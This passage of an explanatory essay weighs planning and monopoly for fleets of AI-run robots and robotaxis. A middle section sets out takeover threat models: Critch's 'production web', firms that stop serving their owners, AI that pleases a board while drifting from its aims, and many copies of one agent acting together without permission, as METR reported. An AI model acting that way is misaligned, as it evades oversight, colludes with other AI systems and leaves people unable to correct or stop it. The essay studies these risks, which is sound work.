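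With the newer method, accepting a rougher answer saves a great deal of time, whereas Shalizi had thought it would save hardly any because ε has so little effect in his formula. But if each of the 12 billion goods in a national plan needed ten inputs, the plan would have about 120 billion nonzeros, some 19 times as many as the largest test problem.

Rough answers can also mislead. Applegate and colleagues describe a problem based on scheduling Ireland's power stations. Another fast solver stopped after 40 seconds and reported a cost more than 13 percent below the true minimum, because its plan slightly broke the problem's limits and so was not feasible. A dispatcher that made this mistake would schedule deliveries that its robots could not complete. PDLP includes a procedure to prevent such violations, and without it the method would have solved only two of the 11 problems.

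More computers help, but with diminishing returns. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides one problem among many graphics chips, which each work on a block of it and then combine their results. In the paper's model of running time, using four times as many chips cuts the time for the main calculation to a quarter but only halves the time spent exchanging results. With enough chips, communication takes up most of the time.

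A harder mathematical problem is that linear programming assumes the thousandth unit takes as many resources as the first, whereas a flight or a robot depot has a large fixed cost however little anyone uses it. Shalizi notes that no general method handles such costs well on a large scale. High fixed costs also make a single operator cheapest, so planning would be hardest in the industries where the cost argument for a single operator is strongest. Shalizi admits that markets handle high fixed costs badly too, because they tend to produce monopolies.

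A company can still plan its own fleet, which is a much smaller task. In 2012, computing time looked like a decisive objection to planning a national economy. It is no longer decisive, although nobody has computed such a plan.

### Who decides what the plan is for

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to decide what to maximise. They would have to choose how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and do the same for every other good in every place. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered linear programming, took the desired ratio of goods as given and looked for the plan that would produce the most goods in that ratio. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* also takes the ratio as given and explicitly leaves aside how planners arrive at their targets.

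A company can compare everything by profit, but that is also a choice of values, because a market serves people in proportion to their money. If a snowstorm left a city with too few working delivery robots, a market would send them to whoever paid most. A public operator could put medicine first, and most voters would probably approve. But voters could hardly rank every parcel, so they would choose broad priorities and leave staff or software to decide whether infant formula goes before a wheelchair battery. Shalizi argues that filling in such details takes as much value judgement as setting the priorities. A dictator would have the same problem, because no single person has real preferences about billions of goods.

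People may also dislike the results of a plan they voted for, which is why Shalizi considered feedback essential. He thought the market's main merit was that producers learn from what sells and what doesn't, and he knew of no other source of feedback as rich and easy to use.

In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (New Left Review, 2019), the writer Evgeny Morozov rejects a central planning board and wants public control of the systems that collect information about what people need. He draws on a scheme by the economist Daniel Saros. At the start of each production cycle, people list what they want in a shared online catalogue and earn a bonus if they later stick to their lists. Independent groups of workers use these lists to decide how much to make, then order their own materials through the same catalogue. They set prices to clear their stock, but their pay doesn't depend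 on sales.

Under this scheme, the catalogue is shared and production is dispersed, like competing power stations on one grid. Saros accepts that the catalogue's administrators and the scientists who judge which resources are scarce would have some of the power bureaucrats used to have. If the catalogue directed robots, that power would be considerable, because a small change in how it ranked requests could redirect thousands of machines.

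Another reply is that nobody needs to fix the goals permanently. Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, describes Aaron Benanav's hope that a socialist economy could keep re-weighing efficiency, ecology, care and free time as circumstances changed. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but political groups would always have a reason to compete for control of the re-weighing.

### A single decision-maker for the world

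In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes the extreme case of central control, a "singleton", which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also consist of many separate people and cultures that all accept the same basic values.

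A global system would become a singleton only if no government could shut it down. Conversely, a singleton might leave all the robots to thousands of private companies and intervene only to prevent wars.

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that independent powers cannot. Two countries may both keep building military robots because neither can trust the other to stop, and a higher authority could hold both to a limit. This is a serious argument about arms races, but it doesn't support letting one company run all the taxis in a city such as Phoenix.

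A bad singleton would be dangerous because no one outside it could correct it, and it might use surveillance and other security technology to last forever. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, better-run neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to those neighbours as a model. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself to reduce the risk of having no outside correction.

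Nick Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human groups have grown from bands to city-states to nations. But that trend has also reversed at times. The United Nations grew from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

### When the only operator gets it wrong

Much smaller monopolies also leave the public and regulators with no other operator for comparison. If one company's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses and another's did not, it would be clear that the fault was avoidable. A sole operator could claim that nobody could have done better, and its regulator might have no way to check.

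*Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) describes how such errors arise. A central authority identifies a problem, its experts devise a sophisticated solution, and the authority imposes it on a large scale without enough feedback from the people affected. It then discovers new problems that the solution cannot handle. The same can happen in a competitive company, but the people affected can often leave.

Outside inspectors and other regions can make up for some of the missing comparison. A country with ten regional operators could compare their costs and accidents even if none of them competed for the same customers. This would work less well if all ten used the same software. EDF, which runs all of France's nuclear power stations, found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in 2021 and then had to shut down others of similar design. Partly for that reason, France imported more electricity than it exported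 in 2022, for the first time in over 40 years. It could import that electricity because its neighbours had separate power stations.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Vipra and Korinek expect the wide use of a few AI models to make lobbying even more worthwhile than it is for technology companies today. Large companies may ask for regulation because they can spread the cost of complying over more customers than a newcomer can. The regulator of a sole operator would also depend on it for data and probably for trained staff. Defenders of public ownership can reply that a state-run operator has no shareholders to enrich, but a government that runs the robots may be reluctant to publicise their failures before an election.

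The operator may also become impossible to punish. California was able to suspend the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, partly because San Franciscans still had Waymo, ordinary taxis and buses. A threat to suspend an operator that delivered every hospital's supplies would be hard to believe.

### What would make an operator answerable

People who want a few operators therefore need a way to dismiss the managers without stopping the machines. The British government did something like this in 2018, when it took over the East Coast railway line from a private operator. The trains kept running because the staff transferred to the new company, a public body owned the track, and leasing companies owned most of the trains. A city that wanted the same power over its robots would need the right to keep the model weights, the maps and the customer records,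 along with the people who understood them, because the robots would sit idle if all of these left with the old operator.

The operator's rules would also have to be public. Residents would need to know which deliveries come first in a shortage, how the operator sets prices and when it may refuse service. The rules would have to be more specific than "essential needs first", so that somebody could show that the operator had broken one.

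Published rules mean little if the software doesn't follow them, so outside auditors would need the dispatcher's records and permission to run their own tests. For example, they could place matched orders from rich and poor districts and compare the waiting times. The operator should not choose the auditors or pay them directly, and a second body should be able to check their work, since auditors can be captured too.

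Finally, customers would need a way to leave. Vipra and Korinek include interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together, among the standards regulators should enforce. A farm could then move its robots and data to another dispatcher. But another dispatcher would have to exist, and keeping one ready costs money. In the town with the $300 network, a reserve that cost a fifth as much as the main wires would add $40 to each household's bill. Each household would still pay $160 less than with two full networks, and the town could credibly threaten to replace its operator.

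## The case that people can lose control whoever owns the machines

Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems one after another, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could take them back. No AI system would have to seize power, and it might matter little whether one company or a thousand had owned the machines. A town can threaten to replace the operator of its machines only while people still decide what those machines do. People who argue about monopoly, competition and public ownership usually take this human control for granted.

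### The production web

The AI researcher Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The first goes roughly as follows.

1. Software companies sell AI tools that read a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can direct their staff without them.
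2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so most firms automate, some of them all the way up to the chief executive.
3. Automated firms can negotiate with each other much faster than with firms run by people. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more among themselves. Once manufacturers with versatile robots join them, the group can operate without any outside supplier. Critch calls it the production web.
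4. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous payments. Goods become plentiful and cheap. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content. Courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
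6. People eventually agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival. By then the firms have strong defences and supply too many daily needs for anyone to shut them down. Production slowly uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

The early steps extend what companies already do. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields used software to tell shop staff what to bake. The last step is a much bigger leap, because it requires firms to keep producing after production is no longer useful to their owners.

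Critch claims that the ending doesn't depend on who takes which step. In his second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate and keep the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then attract the firms by relaxing their rules, and grow rich. Stricter countries must follow or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who stops on the way hurries to catch up.

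If Critch is right, repairing or shutting down one firm's AI would achieve little, since a competitor would take its place. He therefore wants both to reduce the competitive pressure to produce and to build AI systems that care whether people survive. But he wrote all the versions himself, so their common ending illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. One admirer of the post also thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can be wasteful for years without failing, and customers may rebel against a firm that replaces everyone.

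### Is this simply misaligned AI?

An AI system is aligned with someone if it tries to do what that person wants. Several researchers who commented on Critch's post thought his story was just about unaligned AI. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management tools clearly didn't share their owners' goals. Paul Christiano asked why a firm would maximise production if the AI in charge wanted to benefit the shareholders. Such an AI would tell the board what was happening. If food and water ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it had to build factories.

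Critch replied that a board might give up control knowingly. At first it meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this.

A made-up example shows why they might not stop. Two robot operators each earn $10 million a year if both keep human reviews, and $7 million if both drop them and make costly mistakes. If only one drops them, it wins customers and earns $14 million, while the other earns $4 million. Each operator earns more by dropping the reviews whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did. Critch notes that competition law can make it hard for companies to agree on restraint. A government could require both operators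 to keep the reviews, but only if both are under its jurisdiction.

Christiano was not persuaded. He saw an AI that keeps a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people would put a firm or country at only a slight competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income and one person reinvests 95 percent, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument.

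Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny but worried about the early years, when firms and countries would copy whichever rival was growing fastest, including its neglect of human checks. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because even 0.9999 shrinks to almost nothing when multiplied by itself a million times. This calculation applies to errors that compound, and it matters much less if people can find and correct each error before the next.

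Christiano then asked how the American and Chinese makers of some product could cooperate better with each other than their two countries could. A firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, much as Dai expected his battery and robot makers to do after a merger. But such a deal would make both firms' owners richer, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

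Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI departs only slightly from what its developers intended, and the main problem is the competition that makes firms skip the check. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the AI itself is the problem. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to check an AI that runs a city's freight.

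### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains more generally why owners might lose control along with everyone else. Companies, governments and armies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Elections and laws matter too, but they depend on officials, police and judges who can refuse an order. If AI did all this work, institutions could keep running while serving people less and less.

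If workers lose their leverage, the owners of the machines could gain power, as in the story of Apex AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too. An investor might entrust her savings to an AI fund manager that buys shares in AI-run companies. A minister might receive AI advice and have no staff left who could check it. Both could still legally overrule the AI, but doing so would usually leave them worse off than people who let it decide, and after some years they might not know enough to try.

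Culture could change in the same way. People might spend much of their time with AI-made films, news and companions, which could shape what they want and whom they trust. The changes could reinforce one another. Automated firms could spend their profits on lobbying, win looser rules, and automate further. People who had grown fond of AI companions might demand rights for them.

People could also lose control through poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. It treats this loss of control as unintended and caused by many systems, with no single decisive event. Much of the remedy would then have to come after AI was in wide use, through how society adapted to it and met people's needs. Cash payments could interrupt this path, but they would do little in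 Critch's story, where people live well until very late.

### The main criticisms

One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* expected power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. Shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive dividends. If AI systems didn't lie outrageously, owned no property and weren't fighting a world war, the commenter saw no reason why owners would lose their wealth, or why politicians couldn't win votes by opposing an economy that starved its citizens. The commenter wasn't sure these conditions would hold, and saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI able to replace people would secretly work against them.

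One of the paper's authors replied that much harm can be done without lying. A company can manipulate customers with carefully chosen facts, and a chief executive who stops the practice at one firm doesn't stop it at the others. AI systems might also gain decision-making power in practice without any legal rights. The commenter still wanted a concrete, plausible account, step by step, of how even the rich and the politicians lose out. That is a fair request, and the exchange didn't produce such an account. For somebody who owns no shares, though, the outcome could feel much the same whether or not the rich and the politicians also lose out.

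In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another commenter doubted that people would be disempowered if developers could cheaply align each AI, so that it did what its designers intended. A co-author replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. If several local governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw. The co-author wasn't certain, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes cleverer at once.

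Loyal AI also wouldn't make up for its users' lack of wisdom. As another contributor to the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion put it, somebody may care most about avoiding trouble today. An AI could faithfully respect that preference until the person was ruined. An AI that pushed its users towards better choices might save them, but it would then be steering the people who were supposed to control it.

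Moreover, organisations run most AI systems, and their aims can differ from those of the people around them. A delivery robot follows its operator's instructions whatever the residents of the street think, so aligning it perfectly with its operator would not help the residents.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off a political upheaval before the technology justified it. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go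 through.

This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. In the third version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the production web down, and the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. Even today, human control is far from complete. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wants a company to switch off a data centre often can't force it to, because the law protects the company.

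### What machines with bodies add

Much of this could happen with AI that worked only on screens, but such an AI would still need people. If it managed an electricity company, an electrician would have to repair any failed cable, and could refuse or tell a journalist what the company was doing. An AI that directed factories, transport and power could send a machine instead, so it would not need people to carry out its decisions or keep the equipment working.

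Keeping the equipment working is by far the harder part. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but people clean and repair them, and the fleet would not last long without those people. A system that could sustain itself would need robots to maintain its robots, factories to make spare parts, and mines and power stations to supply the factories, and no fleet today is close to having all of these. In Critch's first story, the production web becomes independent only once it includes firms whose robots can build almost anything.

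An AI with money could also begin by hiring people. In the fastest of Critch's versions, AI-run organisations that trade in a digital currency employ about 100,000 carpenters, in teams of ten assisted by robots, to build free houses. The houses make the organisations popular. Within months, more robots replace the carpenters, who receive generous severance pay but can no longer stop the building by going on strike.

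AI is easier to control in some ways when it runs robots. Robots, like factories, are harder to move than software, and police can lock a depot or have its power cut off. But this advantage disappears if the same AI runs the electricity company, or if closing the depot would also stop the city's food deliveries. Few mayors would risk that harm just to test whether they still had control.

Physical production also takes time. By the end of Critch's fastest story, factories take six hours to assemble and each produces five more a day. But Davidson and Hadshar, who expect very rapid growth, estimate that a robot economy would take about a year or more to double for the first time. At that pace, people would have years to notice that factories no longer needed them, though the warning would only be useful if somebody could still act on it.

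### One system, several or many

With one global system, people would be most likely to lose control through a flaw in the system. Every copy would have the flaw, so using one copy to check another might not reveal it. *Scaling sameness*, from the Australian AI safety non-profit Gradient Institute, points out that copies of one model can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. To the people in charge, this agreement looks like successful cross-checking. If the AI misjudged how much water a dam could safely hold, ten copies might all approve an unsafe level, and there would be no independently built system to check their answer.

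Copies could also act together on an aim that nobody had given them. Dai expected copies of one AGI to cooperate easily because they could trust each other, and this would apply equally if their shared aim were bad. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of copies of one developer's AI agents had acted together without permission, though these agents did not control any robots. However, a sole operator has less reason to skip human checks because it has no rivals.

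Several regional systems would be more likely to fail through rivalry. Each government might drop human reviews for fear that its neighbour's factories or army would move ahead. Critch imagines two countries whose AI systems watch for attacks and retaliate automatically, until a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the result is the same because they have orders to retaliate and no information except what the faulty system gives them. Human review helps only if the reviewer has another source of information and permission to wait.

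Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, thought governments would avoid this if their AI advisers were honest. The advisers would warn leaders that their actions were about to get everyone killed, including the leaders themselves, and the few powers that mattered could agree to slow down. Another commenter replied that leaders might trust a system with military decisions because it had done well at everything else. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to a system so bad at predicting disaster.

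An agreement between the AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Near the end of Critch's fastest story, three networks of factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Each network then expands as fast as it can in its own sector.

If there were many small systems, one that went wrong could do less damage, and the others might help to contain it. A farmer who owned three weeding robots could switch them off. The likelier failure is the slow drift of the production web, in which operators gradually give up human reviews. Thousands of operators can't easily agree to keep the reviews, and any operator that keeps them when others don't will lose business. Many small systems are also much less safe if they all run the same robot model.

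In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a slow race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. These are one researcher's guesses, and Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger in either case. If alignment remains unreliable, a single global system is the riskiest arrangement, because nothing outside it could make up for its mistakes. Competition becomes the larger worry if developers solve alignment. In that case, a few regional systems under governments that can negotiate may be easier to restrain than thousands of independent ones, though those governments would also be the most capable of using their machines to fight a war.

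## Does one operator serve a region more cheaply than several?

It is unclear whether fleets of machines are natural monopolies, as power grids are. In the café model, merging the last few chains is worthwhile only if the gains from coordination keep growing with the network. Taxis offer the best test of this, because researchers have records of well over a hundred million trips and can simulate serving them with one fleet or with several.

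### The distance to the nearest car

Before a taxi can carry anyone, it has to reach the passenger. If idle cars stand at random points around a city, the average distance in kilometres to the nearest one is about

**0.5 / √(idle cars per square kilometre)**.

A city of 100 square kilometres with 400 idle cars has four per square kilometre, so the nearest is about 0.25 km from a passenger. If those cars are split evenly between two companies and each passenger uses only one company's app, the distance rises to about 0.35 km.

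| Idle cars in the city | One fleet | Two equal fleets | Added distance | Added time at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 km | 0.35 km | 0.10 km | 19 seconds |
| 40 | 0.79 km | 1.12 km | 0.33 km | 1 minute |

Splitting the fleet in two adds 41 percent to the distance in both rows, because the square root of two is about 1.41. But hardly anyone would notice an extra 19 seconds, and the added distance keeps shrinking as fleets grow. Dense cities can therefore support competing operators more easily than sparsely populated ones.

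The two companies could restore the shorter distance if each kept 400 cars idle, so the cost of having a rival is the cost of a second reserve. Another 400 idle cars would enlarge the total fleet by 9 percent in a city with 4,000 busy cars, but by 50 percent in a city with only 400.

Passengers can also undo the split themselves. Somebody who opens both apps and takes the nearer car is choosing from all 400 again.

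Density can matter more for deliveries than for taxis. The length of the shortest route through many scattered addresses in an area grows with the square root of their number, so two couriers who each serve half the addresses across the whole area drive about 41 percent farther in total than one courier who serves them all. That increase applies to most of the driving for a courier with a full van, but only to the drive to the pickup for a taxi. Small robots that carry one meal at a time are more like taxis.

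### Replaying a year of taxi trips

In 2018 Moe Vazifeh, Paolo Santi and colleagues calculated the smallest number of taxis that could serve New York, using a method described in MIT News' *How many taxis does a city need?* The city's roughly 13,500 taxis were making around 500,000 trips a day. The researchers drew each trip as a point and linked two points if one taxi could finish the first trip in time to start the second. A chain of linked trips is one taxi's work for the day, so the smallest fleet equals the smallest number of chains that together include every trip.

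In a test on 150 million trips from a single year, with no shared rides, a dispatch system given every trip in advance could have managed with up to 40 percent fewer taxis, according to Nature Asia. A version that worked in real time needed about 30 percent fewer and still met more than 90 percent of demand.

These figures compare good software with drivers who were looking for passengers on their own, so they don't measure the benefit of a monopoly. Vazifeh's team also tested competition, and *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility* (Kondor, Bojic and colleagues, 2022) reports that dividing New York's trips among several independent operators raised the number of taxis needed by up to 10 percent. If one perfect dispatcher needed 60 taxis for every 100 on the streets, several would need up to 66, so most of the saving would remain.

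### One more operator in five cities

New York is unusually dense, so Kondor and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, added Singapore, San Francisco, Vienna and Curitiba in Brazil. They took 15 working days of taxi trips from each city and drew random samples of 10 to 100 percent of the trips to represent companies of different sizes. A simulated dispatcher sent the nearest free car to each request. The researchers looked for the smallest fleet that could reach 95 percent of passengers within five minutes.

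The results came close to a straight line:

**fleet = A × trips + B**.

The first term is the number of busy cars, and B is the reserve a company needs to answer any request quickly. Each company needs its own reserve, so m companies need A × trips + mB cars in total. An extra operator therefore adds B cars, whatever its market share. In Manhattan, each extra operator added 2.5 percent to the fleet a monopolist would need, compared with 8.5 percent in Singapore, 37 percent in San Francisco and 67 percent in Curitiba.

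Taxi service in all these cities meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly if we count only cars, because one operator always needs the fewest. But a second taxi fleet in Manhattan would duplicate far less than a second power grid.

When several companies split a market, the smallest need the most extra cars per trip. If three operators in Singapore had 50, 35 and 15 percent of the trips, they would need 8, 16 and 48 percent more cars per trip, respectively, than a monopolist. Kondor and colleagues think this helps to explain why one ride-hailing company so often comes close to a monopoly after fierce competition.

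The 37 percent figure for San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet, is based on 2008 records from a single taxi operator. They contain close to 800,000 trips over three weeks, or about 38,000 a day. Waymo alone now makes about 250,000 trips a week in the city, or 36,000 a day, according to an estimate in Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. It receives only about 15 percent of ride-hailing spending there, so total demand may be about six times as dense as in the old records. With six times the trips and the same reserve, the formula gives about 9 percent for an extra operator instead of 37. This correction is rough because Waymo's service area differs from the old taxi company's and its share of spending may differ from its share of trips.

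A larger fleet also raises only some costs. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts the price of a robotaxi at $50,000 to $175,000. A $100,000 car that lasts five years and makes 20 trips a day costs about $2.74 a trip to buy. Making the same number of trips with nine percent more cars would add about 25 cents to each, and Curitiba's 67 percent would add about $1.84. Idle cars need parking and some cleaning too, but they use little energy.

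Better forecasts would shrink the reserve of idle cars. When Kondor and colleagues gave each operator perfect knowledge of the day's trips, splitting the market required far fewer extra cars in every city except Manhattan, where the reserve was already close to zero. No real company will have that knowledge, and a large one will probably forecast better than a small one because it receives more requests. The simulation also let operators ignore districts with few passengers, so a company that promised to serve those districts would need more idle cars than the simulated operators did.

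*Real-time City-scale Ridesharing via Linear Assignment Problems* (2019) found that small fleets offering shared rides served passengers almost as well as large ones. It used a week of New York taxi trips from May 2013 and reduced the fleet and the number of requests together. With 300 cars, a little over 2 percent of the city's taxis, a fleet could handle 10 percent of the city's taxi demand. But 10 percent of New York's taxi trips is more than many whole cities have.

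### Empty trips back

Cars also drive empty when more people want to go one way than the other. Suppose that in one hour 100 people travel from district A to district B and 100 travel back. A single operator needs no empty trips. If each passenger picks one of two operators at random, each operator will usually carry more people one way than the other, and together they will make about 11 empty trips on average.

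With 10,000 passengers in each direction, the two operators would make about 113 empty trips. That is only ten times as many as with 100 passengers in each direction, so empty trips fall from nearly 6 percent of rides to just over half a percent.

If 120 people go one way and 80 come back, a single operator has to send 40 cars back empty. Two operators would almost always send back 40 between them too, because both are short of cars at the same end, so competition adds almost no cost in this case.

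In *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services*, Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee (2017) prove that if each operator has the same share of demand throughout a city, the total cost of splitting that demand either falls toward zero as demand grows or rises with its square root. The cost rises when a city contains distant clusters with balanced traffic between them, such as San Francisco and Berkeley on either side of the Bay Bridge. New York taxi records for 10 May 2016 fit one pattern in the hour from noon and the other in the hour from 1 p.m.

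When the added cost of splitting a market grows with the square root of demand, the added cost per ride falls towards zero. Splitting is a more serious problem when operators are popular in different places. If one company carries 60 of the 100 passengers from A to B but only 40 of the 100 coming back, and its rival carries the rest, together they make 40 empty trips for every 200 rides. That ratio stays at 20 percent however much the market grows. In simulations based on the New York data, splitting at high demand was 10 to 100 times as costly with uneven shares as with even ones.

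Séjourné and colleagues recommend that some cars serve more than one platform. Many human drivers already do this by keeping both Uber's and Lyft's apps open. A robotaxi's operator controls which rides it takes, so it would need a contract or a city rule to do the same. Their proof covers only the cost of moving empty cars and assumes fixed demand. It does not consider how competition might affect prices or service.

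### What central routing could save

If one system directed most of a city's vehicles, it could also choose their routes to reduce traffic jams. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm et al., 2016) defines the price of anarchy as total travel time when each driver chooses their own fastest route, divided by the lowest total travel time possible if all routes were coordinated.

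In the classic example, two roads lead into a city. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 drivers use it, and proportionally less if fewer do. As the short road is never slower, everybody takes it and needs 60 minutes. If a controller sent 500 drivers round the ring road, they would still need 60 minutes but the others would need only 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

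According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that selfish routing makes the average delay at most 4/3 of the lowest possible if the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic. Selfish routing can be much worse where delays rise more steeply, but the worst cases usually need finely balanced traffic, which real roads may seldom have.

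*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) estimated, from the recorded journeys of thousands of students, that travel in Singapore takes 1.11 to 1.22 times as long when people choose their own routes as it would under perfect central routing. The method tends to overstate this ratio, so perfect central routing would save travellers at most 10 to 18 percent of their travel time.

A robotaxi company with a small share of the traffic could capture very little of this benefit. If it sent its passengers round the ring road, other drivers would enjoy the emptier short road, and the company's passengers would switch to a rival. An operator with nearly all the traffic would avoid that problem, but a city could also avoid it by charging a toll on the short road, whoever owned the cars.

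Other simple rules can achieve much of the same effect. *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion* (Beojone and Geroliminis, 2020) reports simulations in which ride-hailing companies that ignored their effect on traffic made journeys up to 37 percent longer. Making idle cars park instead of cruising for passengers cut that increase to 7 percent.

Coordination between taxis and public transport may be worth more. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) models a robotaxi fleet and a transit agency that each pursue their own interests. The total cost to society is 6 to 7 percent higher than under a coordinated plan in light traffic, and 34 percent higher in heavy traffic. It is more than 50 percent higher if the agency keeps its old timetable. The paper proposes payments that give each operator a reason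 to follow the common plan, so the two would not have to merge.

### Does a larger fleet make better robots?

A larger fleet also collects more recordings for training its robot model. In most studies, a model's errors fall by a similar percentage each time the data doubles. If each doubling removes 10 percent of errors, a company with twice its rival's data makes 10 percent fewer errors, and one with ten times the data makes about 30 percent fewer. The leader's advantage never quite disappears, but returns diminish because each further 10 percent reduction requires as much new data as the company has already gathered.

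In 2025, Waymo researchers trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict what road users would do and to plan the car's path. Performance followed a power law in the computing used for training, so each equal percentage gain required multiplying the computing by the same factor. As computing increased, the best results came from enlarging the model one and a half times as fast as the data. The driving data belongs to Waymo, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment.

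A team that included the Chinese carmaker Li Auto had reported similar results in December 2024, using over 30,000 hours of driving. It also found that adding a little data about a rare situation could greatly improve how the model handled it. Large fleets benefit from this because they meet rare situations sooner. If something happens once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars in California would meet it about three times a quarter at their recent mileage. A fleet a tenth of the size would take about nine months to meet it once.

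Even so, Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in America, found that its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for as it moved into new cities in 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Experience in one city evidently does not fully prepare a fleet for the next.

For robot arms, the variety of training data seems to matter more than the volume. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks and published the results at a conference in 2025. Their robots coped better with unfamiliar rooms and objects as the number of rooms and objects in the training data grew, again following a power law. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same room added almost nothing. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two tasks to succeed about 90 percent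 of the time in new places. A newcomer could easily afford to collect that much data, although tasks like pouring a drink are much simpler than running a kitchen.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, reported in 2025 that a later model, trained in about 100 homes, did chores in an unfamiliar home nearly as well as a model trained in that home. If this holds for other work, a company would need access to many kinds of places more than a huge fleet.

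In November 2025 Generalist AI, an American start-up, said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of physical tasks, was adding 10,000 hours a week, and saw its models improve predictably with more data. If those figures are right, a rival that started from nothing and recorded at the same pace would need about six months to collect 270,000 hours, and by then Generalist would have twice as many. But the evidence is the company's own charts, which it published without the data or the model, so its claims remain unchecked.

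Video of people is also useful for training robots, and a company can buy it without owning any robots. In early 2026 researchers at Nvidia trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands, filmed from their own viewpoint. The model's prediction error fell steadily each time the researchers multiplied the amount of video, and the training made a robot hand more successful at real tasks.

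None of these studies compares two operators in one city. Their results concern economies of scale that extend beyond one region, since driving data recorded in Phoenix can improve a car in Tokyo. The need for data might therefore favour a few worldwide companies, but those companies could still compete on the same streets. Smaller operators could also license a model. Sacra lists Wayve, Applied Intuition, Mobileye and Nuro among the companies that sell driving software to others.

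### How large the shares are now

No robotaxi company is close to providing most taxi trips in San Francisco or Phoenix. In June 2026 Waymo took 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to estimates by the research firm YipitData reported in Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*. In January the shares were 16, 17 and 19 percent. YipitData bases its estimates on emailed receipts in about 1.5 million accounts and counts only trips that start and end inside Waymo's service area.

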